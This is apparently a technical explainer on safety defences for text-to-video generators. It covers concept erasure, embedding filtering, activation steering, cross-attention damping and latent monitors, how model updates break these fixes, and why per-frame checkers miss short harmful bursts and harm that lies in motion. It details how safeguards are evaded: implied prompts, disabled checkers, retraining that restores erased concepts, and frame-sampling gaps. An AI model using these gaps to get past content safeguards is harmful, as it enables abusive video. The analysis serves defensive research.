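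The concepts removed can be broad. Facchiano and colleagues used five pairs of prompts to build a direction for "sequential action", one of the benchmark's time-based categories. The rate of unsafe videos fell from 41.8% to 9.1%. When the prompt described a toddler climbing onto a high window ledge, the edited model added a railing. But GPT-4o judged these videos one frame at a time, which is a poor way to detect harm that emerges across frames. Removing a broad concept also removes more legitimate material. For example, a model that can't show violence is less useful for making a war film, and quality tests on everyday prompts would not reveal the loss.

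Harmful combinations of harmless concepts are harder to remove. To prevent the fake video of two presidential candidates hugging, a developer could erase the candidates, which would block honest satire and campaign material, or erase hugs, which would be absurd. The edit would need to remove the combination and keep its parts, and 1,000 harmless concepts form 499,500 pairs. Rudnik and colleagues also acknowledge that when the unsafe concept is the whole situation, their method can't easily separate it from the rest of the scene and may rebuild the scene to make it safe.

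Erasure is also limited in the car park example. If a developer erased shoving, the arguing men might throw punches instead. FADE might not even prevent the shove, because its router compares the concept's name with the words of the prompt, and the prompt mentions only an argument.

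## Can the generator be steered or monitored while it runs?

A defence can act on the numbers that pass through the generator during a run, without changing the model's weights. Steering alters those numbers to change the video. Monitoring reads them without changing them, and stops the run if the video seems to be turning harmful. Both require access to the model's internals, so an outside developer can't add them to a closed model.

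### Filtering the prompt's embeddings

*SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) steers generation right after the text encoder embeds the prompt. The operator lists phrases for an unwanted concept, and the encoder turns each phrase into a column of a matrix $C$. These columns span the unsafe subspace.

To find the words that pull a prompt towards this subspace, SAFREE leaves out one token at a time and averages the embeddings of the rest, $\bar p_{\setminus i}$. It then measures how much of that average lies outside the subspace:

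$$d_{\setminus i}=(I-P_C)\,\bar p_{\setminus i},\qquad P_C=C(C^{\top}C)^{-1}C^{\top}$$

If leaving out a word makes $d$ longer, the word was pulling the prompt towards the unsafe concept. SAFREE flags a token when the distance without it is more than 1% above the average for the others. It removes the unsafe part of each flagged embedding and projects the result back into the space of the prompt's own embeddings, so that the generator still receives the kind of input it normally does.

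The filtered embeddings guide only part of the run. The number of filtered steps is

$$t'=10\,\sigma\big(1-\cos(p,p_{\text{proj}})\big)$$

rounded to a whole number, where $p$ is the original embedding, $p_{\text{proj}}$ is the projected one and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A prompt that the projection changes more gets more filtered steps. But a cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the formula can't give fewer than 5 steps or more than 9. CogVideoX usually takes 50 steps, and the original prompt guides all the others. During the filtered steps, SAFREE also turns down some low-frequency components of the latent features, which carry the overall layout and colour.

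Yoon and colleagues tested two video models on 296 harmful *SafeSora* prompts and had GPT-4o judge 16 frames from each video. The table shows the share of unsafe videos without and with SAFREE. The prompt counts and totals are calculated from the published percentages.

| Harm | Prompts | ZeroScope | CogVideoX-5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 166 | 72% → 51% | 80% → 59% |
| Racism | 45 | 73% → 58% | 73% → 64% |
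| Sexual content | 33 | 52% → 18% | 76% → 30% |
| Animal abuse | 27 | 67% → 37% | 93% → 48% |
| Terrorism | 25 | 76% → 52% | 76% → 56% |
| All | 296 | 70% → 47% | 79% → 55% |

SAFREE more than halved the number of sexual videos, but about half of the violence prompts still produced unsafe videos. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that SAFREE can fail on prompts that only imply the harm or build up to it in steps. The car-park request, for example, contains no word for a shove that SAFREE could filter out.

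The researchers measured side effects on images, not video. When they removed Van Gogh's style from an image generator, pictures in other artists' styles changed too, by 0.31 on a scale of perceptual difference. Four other methods changed them by 0.05 to 0.13. GPT-4o still recognised the other artists in 85% of the pictures, down from 95%.

### Adding a safety direction to the hidden states

Kundu, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling The REINS*, steer deeper inside the network without a list of concepts. For each model, they generated 500 videos from risky prompts and had a classifier label each video safe or unsafe. They recorded the hidden states at every layer and averaged them over all positions in the video and over the first half of the steps, which gave each video one list of numbers, $r$, per layer.

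They next looked for the direction in which these lists depend most strongly on the labels, using a method called supervised principal component analysis. With only two labels, their formula reduces to the difference between two averages:

$$\delta\;\propto\;\bar r_{\text{safe}}-\bar r_{\text{unsafe}}$$

The paper's appendix describes a more elaborate version, which computes a direction for each step from six components.

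REINS is similar to the refusal vector of Facchiano and colleagues, but it compares safe and unsafe videos instead of safe and unsafe prompts. Under REINS, a mild prompt that led to a violent clip would count as unsafe, so the direction could in principle capture harm that the generator adds by itself. The reported results do not include separate figures for such cases.

During a run, REINS adds the direction to the hidden state $h_j$ at every position $j$ in one layer:

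$$\tilde h_j=h_j+\lambda\delta$$

REINS does this in the first half of the steps, when the layout and main movements form. The best strength, $\lambda$, varies widely between models. Addition alone distorted the colours, so REINS then rescales each channel (one number of the hidden state, taken across all positions) to its original overall size. For example, a channel with the values 3 and 4 at two positions becomes 5 and 6 after a shift of 2, and rescaling brings them to 3.2 and 3.84.

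The generator also makes each prediction twice, with and without the prompt, and amplifies the difference between the two. REINS applies the same shift to both, because the generator would amplify a shift applied to only one.

### Why the middle layers work best

Kundu and colleagues tried steering at different layers and got the best results about halfway through the model, even though the link between hidden states and safety labels grew stronger with depth. In the smallest Wan2.1 model, for example, the best results came from block 15 of 30.

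Early layers have not yet combined the prompt and the noisy latent into a concept such as "a fight", so the steering direction has little to change there. Late layers contain that information, but few layers remain to turn the shift into a coherent scene. Applying the direction at a middle layer leaves enough of the network to produce a different scene.

Steering at the late layers produced a safety rate of 100%, but only because it ruined the videos, and the classifier counts a ruined video as safe. Kundu and colleagues therefore chose the layer with the highest safety rate among those that kept visual and motion quality close to the original.

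### How well REINS worked

The researchers tested six text-to-video models and three that also take a starting image, all with open weights. In the table, "safe" is the share of videos that the classifier passed, without and with REINS. "Quality" is how often an automatic judge of visual quality preferred the steered clip to the unsteered one, so 50% means no difference.

| Model | Safe, *SafeSora* | Quality | Safe, *SafeWatch* | Quality |
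|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-2B | 56% → 92% | 62% | 29% → 54% | 76% |
| CogVideoX-5B | 45% → 60% | 54% | 30% → 39% | 56% |
| Wan2.1-1.3B | 52% → 72% | 51.5% | 24% → 44% | 46.5% |
| Mochi-1 | 41% → 62% | 49% | 44% → 50% | 55.5% |
| Allegro | 51% → 65% | 25.5% | 32% → 43% | 45.5% |
| LTX-Video | 75% → 99% | 62.5% | 46% → 74% | 36% |
| CogVideoX-5B, with image | 47% → 70% | 20% | 8% → 30% | 59% |
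| LTX-Video, with image | 50% → 77% | 12% | 6% → 58% | 38% |
| Wan2.2-5B, with image | 44% → 65% | 13% | 3% → 18% | 14% |

Safety improved in all 18 tests, but the average share of safe videos on *SafeWatch* rose only from 25% to 46%.

With a starting image, the steered clip won only 15% of the quality comparisons on *SafeSora*, compared with 51% for the text-only models, possibly because the image already fixes much of the scene and steering then works against it.

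All these quality scores come from prompts in the two safety datasets, so they don't measure how REINS affects ordinary videos, such as a cookery clip or a birthday party. An operator would also need to know that, because REINS applies the same push to every request, risky or not.

REINS raised the safety rate of Wan2.1-1.3B from 42% to 79% on 500 adversarial prompts from an attack on image generators. A prompt filter raised it to 61%. The filter's 19-point gain was larger than its 15-point gain on ordinary *SafeSora* prompts, although Kundu and colleagues write that it collapsed under this attack. The attack predates REINS and was not aimed at it. The researchers warn that REINS could also steer a model towards unsafe content, a risk with any open-weight model.

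### Choosing the strength during the run

In one experiment, steering the generator strongly enough along a single direction brought the safety rate to about 98%. But a collapsed video also counts as safe, so an operator can't use the safety rate alone to decide how strongly to steer.

Hong, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control*, argue that a fixed strength can be too weak for some videos and too strong for others. Their controller sets a target for the unwanted feature, checks the current state against it at each layer and step, and chooses corrections $u_s$ that keep this total low:

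$$\sum_s\big(\delta z_s^{\top}Q_s\,\delta z_s+u_s^{\top}R_s\,u_s\big)$$

Here $\delta z_s$ is the distance from the target at point $s$ of the run. The first term penalises missing the target, the second penalises large corrections, and the matrices $Q_s$ and $R_s$ set the balance between them. The controller also predicts how later layers will change the state, so it can avoid correcting a video if the feature is already fading.

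The full calculation is impractical for a large video model. A short clip on the 14-billion-parameter Wan2.1 has about 88 million activations at each layer, and the matrix that relates one layer to the next would take more than 30 petabytes to store. Hong and colleagues therefore track only a small set of directions that distinguish prompts with the feature from prompts without it. They report that this produces fewer unsafe videos than earlier methods while preserving quality and fidelity to the prompt.

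### Damping unusual attention

*SafeCA* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) steers the generator in its cross-attention layers, where the prompt influences the video. The team recorded cross-attention for 128 jailbreak prompts and 128 harmless ones. Cross-attention for the two groups differed more as generation went on, most clearly in the deeper layers. Siyuan Liang, the first author, also led the comparison of nine defences.

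SafeCA uses harmless prompts as its reference, and about 64 of them proved enough. For 16 cross-attention blocks and the first 60 steps, it stores the average reading, the spread, the main directions of variation and a threshold. When a new prompt arrives, three factors scale down the words whose readings look abnormal:

- Masking shrinks any reading above the threshold. A reading one unit above it keeps about half its strength, and a reading two units above keeps a quarter.
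- Energy normalisation pulls readings back to within 0.2 standard deviations of the harmless average.
- A semantic adapter reduces the signal by up to 5% when the overall pattern leaves the usual range.

These settings also affect harmless prompts. The researchers suggest a threshold at about the 85th percentile of the harmless readings, which leaves 15% of them above it. The limit of 0.2 standard deviations is tighter. If the readings follow a bell curve, 42% of those from harmless prompts exceed it.

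In the main results below, "similarity" compares harmless videos made with and without the defence, frame by frame, and 1 means identical.

| Defence | ASR, *T2VSafetyBench* | ASR, *SafeWatch* | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.3% | 28.3% | 1 |
| Keyword list | 45.4% | 19.3% | 1 |
| VideoEraser | 43.3% | 15.3% | 0.11 |
| SAFREE | 39.6% | 16.7% | 0.19 |
| T2VShield | 29.7% | 15.0% | 0.38 |
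| SafeCA | 23.9% | 13.3% | 0.34 |

SafeCA cut the attack success rate by more than half on both sets and added 0.1 seconds per clip, compared with 17 seconds for T2VShield. It beat T2VShield by less than two points on 300 *SafeWatch* prompts, a difference that could be due to chance.

Harmless videos changed a great deal, according to the similarity scores. They did not necessarily get worse, since a small early change can lead to a different but equally good scene, and SafeCA's videos were as smooth as the originals. But stronger protection did change them more. Adding the other two factors to masking lowered the ASR from 34.7% to 23.9% and increased the change in harmless videos' content from 0.018 to 0.032 on the researchers' scale.

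Results for SAFREE are inconsistent. It had almost no effect on CogVideoX in the nine-way comparison, but Liang, Qiu and colleagues report that it cut the attack success rate on CogVideo from 62.1% to 36.5%. Both studies used 280 prompts from the same benchmark, so the discrepancy most likely comes from a difference in setup.

SafeCA responds to prompts that look unusual, so it might treat a calmly worded request for something violent as normal and react to a surreal but innocent one. It may also miss complex prompts and harm that a prompt implies over a long stretch of time, according to its paper.

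### Reading a half-finished video

Pang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Unsafe Video Generation*, built a monitor called the Latent Variable Defense. To train it, they generated videos with the model MagicTime, using prompts from 4chan and from Lexica, a site for sharing image prompts. They showed 2,112 of the videos to 403 participants in the United States, who rated 30 each. The final dataset has 937 unsafe videos: 590 distorted or weird, 579 terrifying, 445 pornographic, 204 violent or bloody and 39 political, with some videos in several categories. The researchers themselves labelled similar sets from two other generators, AnimateDiff and VideoCrafter.

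A noisy latent looks like static, but each prediction the generator makes implies an estimate of the finished video. In the notation used earlier for Wan, with the current latent $x_t$ and the predicted direction $v$, the estimate is

$$\hat x_1=x_t+(1-t)\,v$$

The three generators in this study use an older formula for the same purpose. The decoder turns the estimate into rough frames, and a detector trained for that step labels them "safe" or "unsafe". The defence does this for the first few of 50 steps and stops the run if enough of the labels are "unsafe".

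The operator chooses how many steps to read and how many votes to require. The table shows what share of harmless videos the defence would stop and what share of unsafe videos it would miss.

| "Unsafe" votes needed | MagicTime: harmless stopped | MagicTime: unsafe missed | VideoCrafter: harmless stopped | VideoCrafter: unsafe missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 66% | 2% | 69% | 1% |
| 2 of 3 | 33% | 5% | 37% | 5% |
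| 3 of 3 | 10% | 9% | 13% | 20% |
| 6 of 20 | 26% | 1% | 44% | 2% |
| 12 of 20 | 2% | 1% | 13% | 6% |
| 20 of 20 | 0% | 19% | 0% | 34% |

Increasing the number of steps from three to 20 raised the best accuracy from 90% to 99% on MagicTime, from 91% to 92% on AnimateDiff and from 84% to 91% on VideoCrafter. These figures are slightly inflated because Pang and colleagues picked the best voting rule for each case after seeing the test results.

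Voting seems to matter more than checking early. A single detector stopped 32% of harmless MagicTime videos at the first step and 44% when it checked the finished video. A group of detectors voting on the finished video might have done as well as the 20 votes, but the researchers did not test this.

### What early stopping saves

MagicTime takes 85 seconds to generate a video, and its first three steps take about 5 seconds. Stopping an unsafe video at that point saves about 80 seconds. The researchers' claim of a tenfold saving is based on reading five steps, which takes about a tenth of the full time.

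That saving applies only to requests that the monitor stops. The imaginary service described earlier receives 1,000 unsafe requests in a million. The rule of 12 votes in 20 would stop about 990 unsafe videos there and save 14 hours of computing out of nearly 24,000, but it would also stop about 20,000 harmless videos. Early stopping is therefore more useful to a service under heavy attack than to one whose users are mostly harmless.

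The monitor needs a separate detector for each category of harm at every step it reads, so the researchers trained 50 per category and 250 per generator. Each detector took just under 10 minutes to train, for a total of up to 42 hours per generator.

Newer monitors for image generators are simpler. *FlowGuard* (2026) uses linear decoding to get an approximate picture of the latent, which takes little compute to produce, and runs a detector on it. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (2026) needs only a linear classifier to interpret the activations that the generator already computes with and without the prompt. *InGuard* (2026) combines steering with monitoring. It first suppresses unsafe content in the embeddings, then aborts the run if the latent still looks risky. For video, Cao and colleagues tested a guard that reads hidden states during streaming.

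### What the detectors can miss

The Latent Variable Defense doesn't use the prompt, so clever wording doesn't directly fool it. Using 20 generation steps, it still detected 91% to 99% of unsafe videos from prompts disguised by an attack called SneakyPrompt. But SneakyPrompt targets filters on the prompt or the finished picture, not detectors that work during generation.

A change in how people use the generator can affect detection more. When AnimateDiff started from an image instead of a prompt, the rule of 12 votes in 20 caught 87% of unsafe videos, down from 95%. The strictest rule, 20 of 20, caught 21%, down from 74%. VideoCrafter's results barely changed under the 12-vote rule. The researchers did not measure false alarms on harmless videos that start from an image.

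Pang and colleagues also acknowledge that the defence may miss kinds of harm outside its five categories. Political videos, with only 39 examples from MagicTime, were the hardest to detect from a few steps. An argument that turns into a shove would count as violence, but the early estimates show little more than outlines, and the researchers did not test whether these reveal how a scene will end.

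## Why are model-level fixes rigid when a model is closed or often updated?

Pang and colleagues' monitor uses 250 detectors for each generator, so an operator who switches to a new generator has to train another 250. Liang and colleagues treat this kind of dependence as a reason to leave the model alone. They describe model-level defences as rigid, and their own defence works only on the prompt and the finished video. In full, the argument has four premises:

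1. A model-level fix needs the generator's weights or hidden states.
2. Outsiders have neither when the model is closed.
3. Each fix is fitted to one architecture and one version.
4. New versions arrive faster than anyone can rebuild and test the fix.

Liang and colleagues make the first three points in some form. The fourth extends the argument to operators who have the weights. For outsiders, the first two points are enough. The last two also apply to the model's owner, but alone they show only that a fix takes recurring work.

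### Who has access

The first premise is true by definition, and the second nearly always holds. One exception would be hosted fine-tuning, in which the provider trains a private copy of the model on a customer's examples, so the customer could change the weights without seeing them. But Google, which sells its Veo video models through the Gemini API, ended tuning for all models on that API in May 2025, according to its release notes (Google, 2026).

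Access to a model's intermediate states is not enough to make a fix work. Liang and colleagues did not run SAFREE on Open-Sora because they considered the intermediate states of such a model hard to reach. Open-Sora has open weights, so anyone can read those states, but SAFREE suited its second version badly. When Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this combination in *EraseAnything++*, SAFREE cut the share of frames with nudity from 58.6% to 32.1%, but a score for generating ordinary objects on request fell from 90.5 to 48.5.

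### What an update can break

| What changes | Example | What the operator has to find or train again |
|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | T5 in place of CLIP | SAFREE's unsafe subspace; FADE's key and value edits and its router's thresholds |
| Number, order or type of layers | 30 blocks in the smallest Wan2.1, 42 in CogVideoX-5B | The layer and direction for REINS; SafeCA's stored readings; any edited weight matrix |
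| Latent space | Stronger compression in Wan2.2-5B | Detectors that read the latent directly; FADE's adapters |
| Sampling steps | 25 steps in place of 50 | The detectors that Pang and colleagues trained for each step, and their voting rule |

Changing the number of steps can also change the effect of a fix that still runs. SAFREE filters five to nine steps, which is a small part of a 50-step run but would be most or all of an eight-step run on a faster model.

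An update rarely changes everything, but it can change the parts of a model that a fix depends on. For example, Wan-AI lists the main differences between Wan2.1 and Wan2.2. The larger Wan2.2 models have two networks of about 14 billion parameters each. One handles the early, noisy steps, which set the layout, and the other adds detail in the later steps. An operator who had erased a concept from Wan2.1 would have two networks to edit in Wan2.2. REINS steers during the first half of the steps, so it would need a separate direction for each network active in those steps.

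The larger models seem to have kept the old latent space. In one test, the developers combined Wan2.1's network with one of the new ones, which would make little sense if the two used different latents. The 5B model has a new latent space with a sixteenth of the video's height and width, compared with an eighth in Wan2.1, so a 1280 by 720 pixel frame becomes 80 by 45 positions instead of 160 by 90.

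A fix can also fail after an update that leaves every part of the model the same shape. The developers trained Wan2.2 on 83.2% more videos and 65.6% more images than Wan2.1. They did not disclose how the training methods differed, according to *Mixture of Video Experts*, an article about the release. New training can change where a network represents a concept, so an old edit might load without an error but no longer remove anything. The operator would find out only by testing it.

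### Why older erasure methods struggle on newer generators

Developers designed many erasure methods for Stable Diffusion, an older family of image generators. Fan and colleagues give three reasons these methods do badly on Flux, a newer image generator, and on Open-Sora.

First, model-level fixes can depend on which layers a model has. Methods such as ESD and UCE, which calculates new weights directly, mainly edit the cross-attention layers. Flux and Open-Sora have no separate cross-attention layers because they process words and picture together, though Wan, another new generator, still has them.

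The second is the text encoder. Some methods search for words related to the concept by comparing embeddings. Stable Diffusion uses CLIP, which works well for single words, while the newer models use T5, which is designed for whole sentences. Fan and colleagues found that the three words closest to "nude" in T5's vocabulary were "lean", "deer" and "girl". T5's output for a prompt is also about 18 times larger than CLIP's (256 by 4,096 numbers, compared with 77 by 768), so such searches take a lot of computation.

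The third reason applies only to video. A concept that is absent from the opening frames can appear later because the network shares information between frames. Fan and colleagues tested a version of their method that erased nudity only from the first frame. Among videos with no nudity in the first tenth, it appeared later in 23.6%, compared with 7.2% when the method erased nudity across the whole clip.

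The older methods were also tested on Flux with 4,703 prompts from a collection of unsafe requests. A detector counted exposed body parts in the images. FID is the still-image equivalent of FVD, and lower is better.

| Method on Flux | Body parts detected | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 605 | 21.3 |
| ESD-x | 506 | 23.1 |
| ESD-u | 312 | 22.5 |
| UCE | 173 | 30.7 |
| EraseAnything++ | 182 | 21.7 |

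These results are more mixed than Fan and colleagues suggest when they call direct adaptation of the older methods infeasible. One version of ESD removed only 16% of the detections, while the other removed 48%. UCE removed more than the new method did but greatly reduced image quality. The total number of detections is also a crude measure, since 209 of the original 605 were armpits or feet. Every result is from Flux, so the table does not show how much effectiveness each method lost in the move from Stable Diffusion.

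### What carries over

EraseAnything++ is itself an example of a method that moved from images to video. At each training step, it calculates the direction that best removes the concept, $g_e$, and the direction that best preserves everything else, $g_p$. If the two conflict by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$, it corrects the step:

$$d=g_e+\lambda g_p,\qquad \lambda=\max\left(0,\ \frac{-g_p\cdot g_e-\varepsilon}{\lVert g_p\rVert^2}\right)$$

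Suppose $g_e=(1,0)$, $g_p=(-1,1)$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$. Then $\lambda=0.475$ and the corrected step is $(0.525,\,0.475)$. This step moves only about half as far towards erasure, and $g_p\cdot d=-0.05$, so the damage to other abilities stays at the limit. To save time, the method estimates $\lambda$ from changes in the loss instead of calculating the two directions separately.

The same tolerance worked on Flux and Open-Sora. On Open-Sora, the method reduced the share of frames with nudity from 58.6% to 17.3%, while the score for ordinary objects fell only from 90.5 to 89.4. The operator still has to train a separate fix for each generator, but training took only 1,000 steps and the stored changes amount to less than 0.01% of the model's parameters. FADE likewise used the same training settings for four models but needed a new edit and new adapters for each.

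The evidence on how rival video methods transfer is weaker. Fan and colleagues report that T2VUnlearning cut a classifier's accuracy on erased objects in Open-Sora from 78.4% to 7.6%, and that accuracy on the other objects fell to 54.0%. All three figures match the published results for CogVideoX-2B, so they may come from that earlier paper, in which case they are not evidence about Open-Sora. The comparison of nine defences gives firmer evidence that results can change with the generator. In that comparison, adversarial training cut the attack success rate to zero on CogVideoX but only to 34% on Open-Sora.

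### Estimating a setting for a new model

Kundu and colleagues offer a shortcut for one part of the work, which is choosing the strength $\lambda$ with which REINS adds its safety direction $\delta$. To avoid a search for each model, they calculate a scale from the model's average hidden state $\bar h$:

$$\rho=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\lVert\bar h\rVert}{\cos(\bar h,\delta)}\right],\qquad \lambda\propto\rho^{1.3}$$

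The idea is that a model needs a larger push if its hidden states are larger or point less in the safe direction. If $\rho$ doubles, the estimated strength rises by a factor of about 2.5.

It is hard to judge how accurate this rule is, because Kundu and colleagues call it approximate but give no error or measure of fit. Their main results use strengths found by search, so they do not show how well REINS works with an estimated strength. The reported best strength for one model, Allegro, also differs between the text (3) and the table of settings (30).

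Small errors in the exponent matter because the best strength varies widely between models. The strengths in the table range from 5 for the smallest Wan2.1 model to 410 for CogVideoX-5B with a starting image. Under the rule, that 82-fold range corresponds to a 30-fold range in $\rho$. If the true exponent were 1.2 or 1.4, extrapolating from one end of the range to the other would give a strength that is wrong by a factor of about 1.4. The formula also becomes unstable when the hidden states are nearly perpendicular to $\delta$, because it divides by a number close to zero.

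The operator can probably reuse the choice of layer, since all nine models used a block halfway through the network, but has to find a new direction for each model. The hidden state at each position contains between about 1,920 and 4,096 numbers, depending on the model, so a direction from one model often has the wrong length for another. Finding a new one requires generating and labelling 500 new videos. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, making and labelling those videos, calculating the direction and testing the steered model took less than 24 hours on one processor.

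### How fast the models change

The dates below cover Alibaba's Wan and the video models on Google's Gemini API.

| Date | Event | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Four Wan2.1 models | Open |
| April 9, 2025 | Veo 2, general release | Closed |
| May 2025 | Wan2.1-VACE, for creating and editing video | Open |
| July 17, 2025 | Veo 3, preview | Closed |
| July 28, 2025 | Wan2.2 | Open |
| September 9, 2025 | Veo 3, general release | Closed |
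| October 15, 2025 | Veo 3.1, preview | Closed |
| November 12, 2025 | Shutdown of the Veo 3 previews | Closed |
| March 31, 2026 | Veo 3.1 Lite, preview | Closed |
| June 30, 2026 | Gemini Omni Flash, preview; shutdown of Veo 2 and Veo 3 | Closed |
| Early August 2026 | Wan3.0, public beta | Closed |
| August 7, 2026 | Wan-Animate-2, for animating characters | Open |
| August 27, 2026 | Gemini Omni Flash, general release | Closed |

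The Google dates come from Google's release notes, and the Wan2.2 date comes from Wan-AI's download page. Alibaba Cloud's press release, *Alibaba Releases Wan2.2 to Uplift Cinematic Video Production* (2025), followed a day later. The two Wan2.1 dates come from Tech Edition's *Alibaba unveils Wan2.2 open-source video generation models for cinematic content creation*. Dates can differ between platforms. For example, Google Cloud's *Model versions* lists Veo 3 as released on July 29, 2025, about six weeks before its general release on the Gemini API.

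Google's shortest gap between versions was about three months, and Wan2.2 came about five months after Wan2.1. Rebuilding a fix takes far less time. FADE needs about four hours per concept, the two trained defences in the nine-way comparison took about 12 hours each, and Pang and colleagues' detectors took up to 42 hours. The fourth premise is therefore false if "rebuild" means only computing time.

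Testing takes longer. Suppose an operator runs all 5,151 prompts in Miao and colleagues' benchmark with three seeds, both with and without the fix. At CogVideoX1.5's speed of 550 seconds per clip, one processor would need more than six months to make the roughly 31,000 clips, but a hundred would finish in two days. The premise that model-level fixes are rigid is therefore plausible for a small research group but not for a company that runs a video service. Published work does lag behind model releases. Li and colleagues did their main FADE tests in 2026 on the smallest Wan2.1 model, from February 2025. That lag reflects research budgets and publishing schedules, so it is a poor guide to how fast a provider could work.

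The provider also knows in advance what the next version will contain, and can make safety part of each training run. Filtering the training data is especially easy to carry over to a new version, because a classifier that removes unsafe clips does not depend on the generator's layers. But filtering can be expensive and can harm the model, as Fan and colleagues write of Stable Diffusion 2. Kundu and colleagues write that safety fine-tuning needs large labelled datasets and can reduce general quality.

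### External filters age as well

A prompt filter keeps running after the model is updated, but it may no longer be strict enough. If the new generator can turn a prompt into a convincing fight and the old one couldn't, the same filter becomes less safe by allowing that prompt. Open-Sora-Plan had a low rate of harm in Miao and colleagues' test partly because it failed to depict some prompts convincingly.

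However, a more capable model does not always produce more harm. In Kundu and colleagues' tests without a defence, CogVideoX-5B made more unsafe videos than the smaller CogVideoX-2B from *SafeSora* prompts, but about as many from *SafeWatch* prompts. Neither comparison follows one generator through successive versions, which would test more directly how a filter's effectiveness changes as a model is updated.

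New features create clearer gaps in defenses. Wan3.0 accepts web pages, PDFs and slide decks as well as text, images, audio and video, according to The Next Web's *Alibaba launches Wan3.0, its 30-second video model, days after raising $10bn*. A filter that checks only the typed prompt would miss anything in those pages or files. Gemini Omni Flash lets users edit a video through conversation, so a harmful result could come from several requests that each look harmless.

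Longer clips also weaken checks on the output. Wan3.0 can generate 30 seconds at once, twice as much as Wan2.7. A classifier that samples ten frames per clip sees a frame about every half second in a five-second clip, but only about every three seconds in a 30-second clip. The operator can fix this by sampling more frames. External filters still need testing after each update, but an outsider can test and change them without the provider's help.

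### Downloaded weights

External filters are optional for anyone who runs open weights. Fan and colleagues note that users easily bypass the safety checkers supplied with popular software for image generators. REINS and SafeCA have the same weakness because they are extra code that runs alongside the model. Even changes to the weights themselves may not last. Kundu and colleagues cite studies of image generators in which a little further training brought back erased concepts. The search by Xie and colleagues recovered part of an erased concept without any training. Changing the weights can still stop a casual user who downloads a model and runs it unchanged, but it gives much less protection against someone with the skill and computing power to retrain it.

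A publisher also cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Tech Edition reports that people had downloaded Alibaba's earlier Wan models more than 5.4 million times by the time Wan2.2 came out. If a later version were safer, anyone who wanted the older behaviour could keep using the old files. A publisher therefore has more reason than the provider of a closed model to make the weights safe before release.

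### What each operator can do

The provider of a closed model can use model-level fixes, and their rigidity is little reason to avoid them. The provider has to rebuild and retest the fixes for each version, but this is a modest amount of work compared with training the generator. Shutting down old versions also limits how many it has to maintain. It still needs external filters for harm that the fixes miss, and it can adjust the filters between releases.

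A developer who builds on a closed service can use only external filters, and the provider decides when the model changes. On June 15, 2026, Google announced in its release notes that Veo 2 and Veo 3 would shut down on the Gemini API on June 30. Developers had 15 days to move to another model and check that their filters still worked with it. Google's *Gemini deprecations* explains that a shutdown turns the model off, so they could not stay on the old version. A developer can prepare by keeping a fixed set of test prompts, including harmless ones, and running it on each new version before switching.

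An operator who runs open weights can use every kind of defence and can also refuse to update. A fix that works only on Wan2.2 is adequate for a service that stays on Wan2.2. That model has become an unusually stable target because it is the last main Wan video model with open weights, according to The Next Web. Alibaba still publishes some specialised models, such as Wan-Video's *Wan-Animate-2* (2026). But researchers who have spent a year learning to edit Wan2.2 cannot apply those edits to Wan3.0, because its weights are closed, and an operator who wants Wan3.0's longer clips has to give up access to the weights.

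## What do checks on the finished video miss?

Anyone who receives a finished video can check it, even if the model is closed, and the check can catch harm that wasn't in the prompt. The usual tool is a per-frame checker, an image classifier that judges frames one at a time and blocks the clip if any inspected frame looks unsafe. It can miss harm in the frames it skips, and inspecting more frames helps with that. It can also miss harm that lies in the movement, because no single frame shows it, however many are inspected.

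### Harmful frames that the checker skips

Developers differ on how many frames to inspect. *SANA-Streaming* (2026), which describes a video-editing model, suggests checking frames from the beginning, middle and end of a clip or, where requirements are stricter, screening every frame or short segments. The filter for the family of NVIDIA models described in *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) classifies every frame. The frame classifier in the nine-way comparison checked ten frames, and on CogVideoX it stopped almost nothing.

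Suppose a clip has $N$ frames and $d$ consecutive frames are harmful. The checker inspects $k$ frames, placed so that every frame in the clip is equally likely to be inspected. Each inspected frame then has a $d/N$ chance of falling within the harmful burst, so on average $kd/N$ of them do. The chance that at least one does can't be higher than that average:

$$P(\text{caught}) \le \frac{kd}{N}$$

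If a checker inspects 8 of 97 frames and the burst is 6 frames long, the limit is $48/97$, or about one half. Such a burst lasts about a quarter of a second in a four-second clip.

The checker reaches this limit if it spaces its frames evenly from a random starting point, because the gaps are about 12 frames and two inspected frames never fall in the same burst. If it picks all eight at random, some land close together and the chance of detection drops to 41%. With only three frames, the limit is 19%. These figures assume that the classifier recognises every harmful frame it inspects.

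Inspecting every sixth frame, 16 in total, would guarantee that at least one inspected frame falls in any six-frame burst. But every extra frame adds another chance of a false alarm. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless frames, and its errors were independent, it would block 0.8% of harmless clips when it inspected 8 frames and 9.2% when it inspected all 97. Neighbouring frames look alike, so real errors cluster and the increase would be smaller. An operator who inspects more frames should still remeasure false alarms, and may have to raise the threshold.

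### Why frame scores can't show order

Let a clip $V$ have frames $f_1,\dots,f_T$, and let $s(f)$ be the classifier's risk score for a frame. A checker that inspects every frame gives the clip its highest frame score:

$$b(V)=\max_{1\le t\le T}s(f_t)$$

Now shuffle the frames to make a new clip, $V_\pi$.

1. The shuffled clip contains exactly the same frames, so it has the same list of scores in a different order.
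2. The largest number in a list does not depend on the order of the list, so $b(V_\pi)=b(V)$.
3. The checker compares that number with a fixed threshold, so it gives both clips the same verdict.

In the first of three frames from the argument in the car park, the men stand close together. In the second, one has a hand on the other's chest, and in the third, the other man is off balance a step further back. In that order the frames show a shove, but in reverse they could show a man steadying someone who has stumbled. If the checker scores the frames 0.10, 0.30 and 0.20 and uses the highest score for the clip, the clip scores 0.30 in either order, so the checker can't block the shove without also blocking the reversed clip.

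This holds for any threshold and any classifier that judges frames separately, but only approximately for a checker that samples frames, because shuffling can change which frames it inspects.

The same argument covers some checkers that take in the whole video. A video encoder turns a clip into a list of numbers, and a simple one does this frame by frame and averages the results:

$$g(V)=\Phi\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\psi(f_t)\right)$$

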